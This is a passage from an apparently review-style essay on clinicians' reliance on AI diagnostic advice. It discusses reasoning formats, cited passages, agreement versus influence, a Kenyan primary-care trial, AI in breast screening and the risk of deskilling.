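Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists matched wrong advice less often when GPT-4 gave its reasoning than when it gave a ranked list, but about as often as when it gave only a diagnosis. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of reasoning persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got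 right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also left fewer cases in which the format could make a difference.

The ranked list gives designers a reason to be cautious about showing options instead of an answer. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, which would discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. Such a list looks like good practice because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses.

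Citations are another way to make advice easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from its medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and the passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

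Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and made 23 new ones by changing right answers to wrong ones. These changes did more good than harm unless a new mistake is more than 4.8 times as bad as a corrected one. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

Cited passages that appeared to support CORA's answer seemed to make physicians more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it and 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted its answer 34.8% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it and 92.0% if none did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing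 that the answer is correct.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have judged the passages more favorably. An experiment that randomly varied citation quality could separate the two explanations.

### Why agreement is not influence

Spitzer and colleagues counted how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, but a radiologist can make the same mistake as a model without being influenced by it. To tell influence from coincidence, researchers need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice. In the invented example below, a doctor answers yes or no for each of 100 scans.

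| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Scans | Agrees with AI at the end | Changed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 66 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | Yes | Yes, for the better |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Yes | Yes, for the worse |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | No | No |

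The doctor and the AI first disagreed on 28 scans. The doctor switched to the AI's answer on eight of them and rejected its advice on the other 20. They ended up agreeing on 80 scans, so someone who saw only the final decisions might wrongly think that the doctor defers to the AI.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four samples it describes add up to 314 clinicians. In each study, clinicians recorded a judgement, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The influence index in the table is the increase in agreement with the AI from the first judgement to the final decision, corrected for chance agreement.

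| Study | Final agreement with AI | Decisions switched to match AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

In a study of seven orthopaedists, agreement was almost the same for spine X-rays and knee scans, but the AI changed about six times as many decisions on the X-rays. The size of this difference is uncertain because so few orthopaedists took part.

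The radiologists who read knee scans often rejected correct advice that would have fixed a mistake. Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to make them more aware of what AI can do. I'm not convinced this would help. The radiologists alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so when they disagreed, each was right about equally often, and always switching to the AI's answer would have gained almost nothing. The radiologists needed a way to tell which advice was right, and trusting AI more wouldn't give them that.

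Counting every match with a wrong AI prediction as overreliance can greatly overstate how many mistakes the AI caused. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of these cases, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, so at most 12 were new mistakes. The AI's agreement could still do harm in the other 81, because a pathologist whose mistake is confirmed by a machine may be less likely to ask a colleague.

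### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Few large trials have tested language models on real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one from 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers with three-year diplomas treated 9,691 patients. About half the officers had a language model that read their notes and raised alerts.

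Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could easily have been due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Experts rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better with AI, so the model seems to have improved the officers' work without detectably improving their patients' health. Most patients recover from common infections anyway, so better advice can reduce the failure rate only slightly.

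The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. They considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28.4%. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was apparently a bigger problem than following bad advice. But because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, the trial provides much less information than a reader study about how officers respond to the model's mistakes.

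### Breast screening

The trade-off between finding cancers and recalling women for further tests is easier to see in screening because programmes count both. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report both counts for Sweden's MASAI trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk scores, and one read the rest.

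| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with almost no increase in false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The programme as a whole therefore got better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, rather than just lowering its decision threshold.

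Finding more cancers also leads to unnecessary treatment, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The table doesn't show this trade-off. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and such cancers are more likely to be harmless. Recall and false-positive rates don't measure the harm of unnecessary treatment, because a harmless cancer counts as a correct detection.

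There is little evidence on whether clinicians or patients understand such trade-offs. The trials and reader studies in this section measured diagnoses, treatment, workload or health. They did not test whether a radiologist could say how many more false alarms she now raised for each extra cancer found, or whether a woman invited to screening knew it could lead to unnecessary treatment. Researchers can test this kind of understanding, as work on patient decision aids shows. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) collected 2,675 responses on whether people would choose an AI or a human diagnosis, and varied facts such as whether the AI was more accurate. The responses show what people prefer, but people can prefer the more accurate option without knowing which errors it makes.

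### Loss of unaided skill

A system that improves clinicians' decisions could still leave them less able to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards.

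The doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to the AI pointing things out. But the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The results also don't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were only paying less attention, a lapse they might correct within days of switching the AI off.

In early interviews for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most physicians did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, but they did raise loss of skill as a risk. They seem to see it as a gradual danger. Any such loss will also distort later reader studies, because clinicians who have become worse at working alone will appear to gain more from AI, even if neither the AI nor their performance with it has changed.
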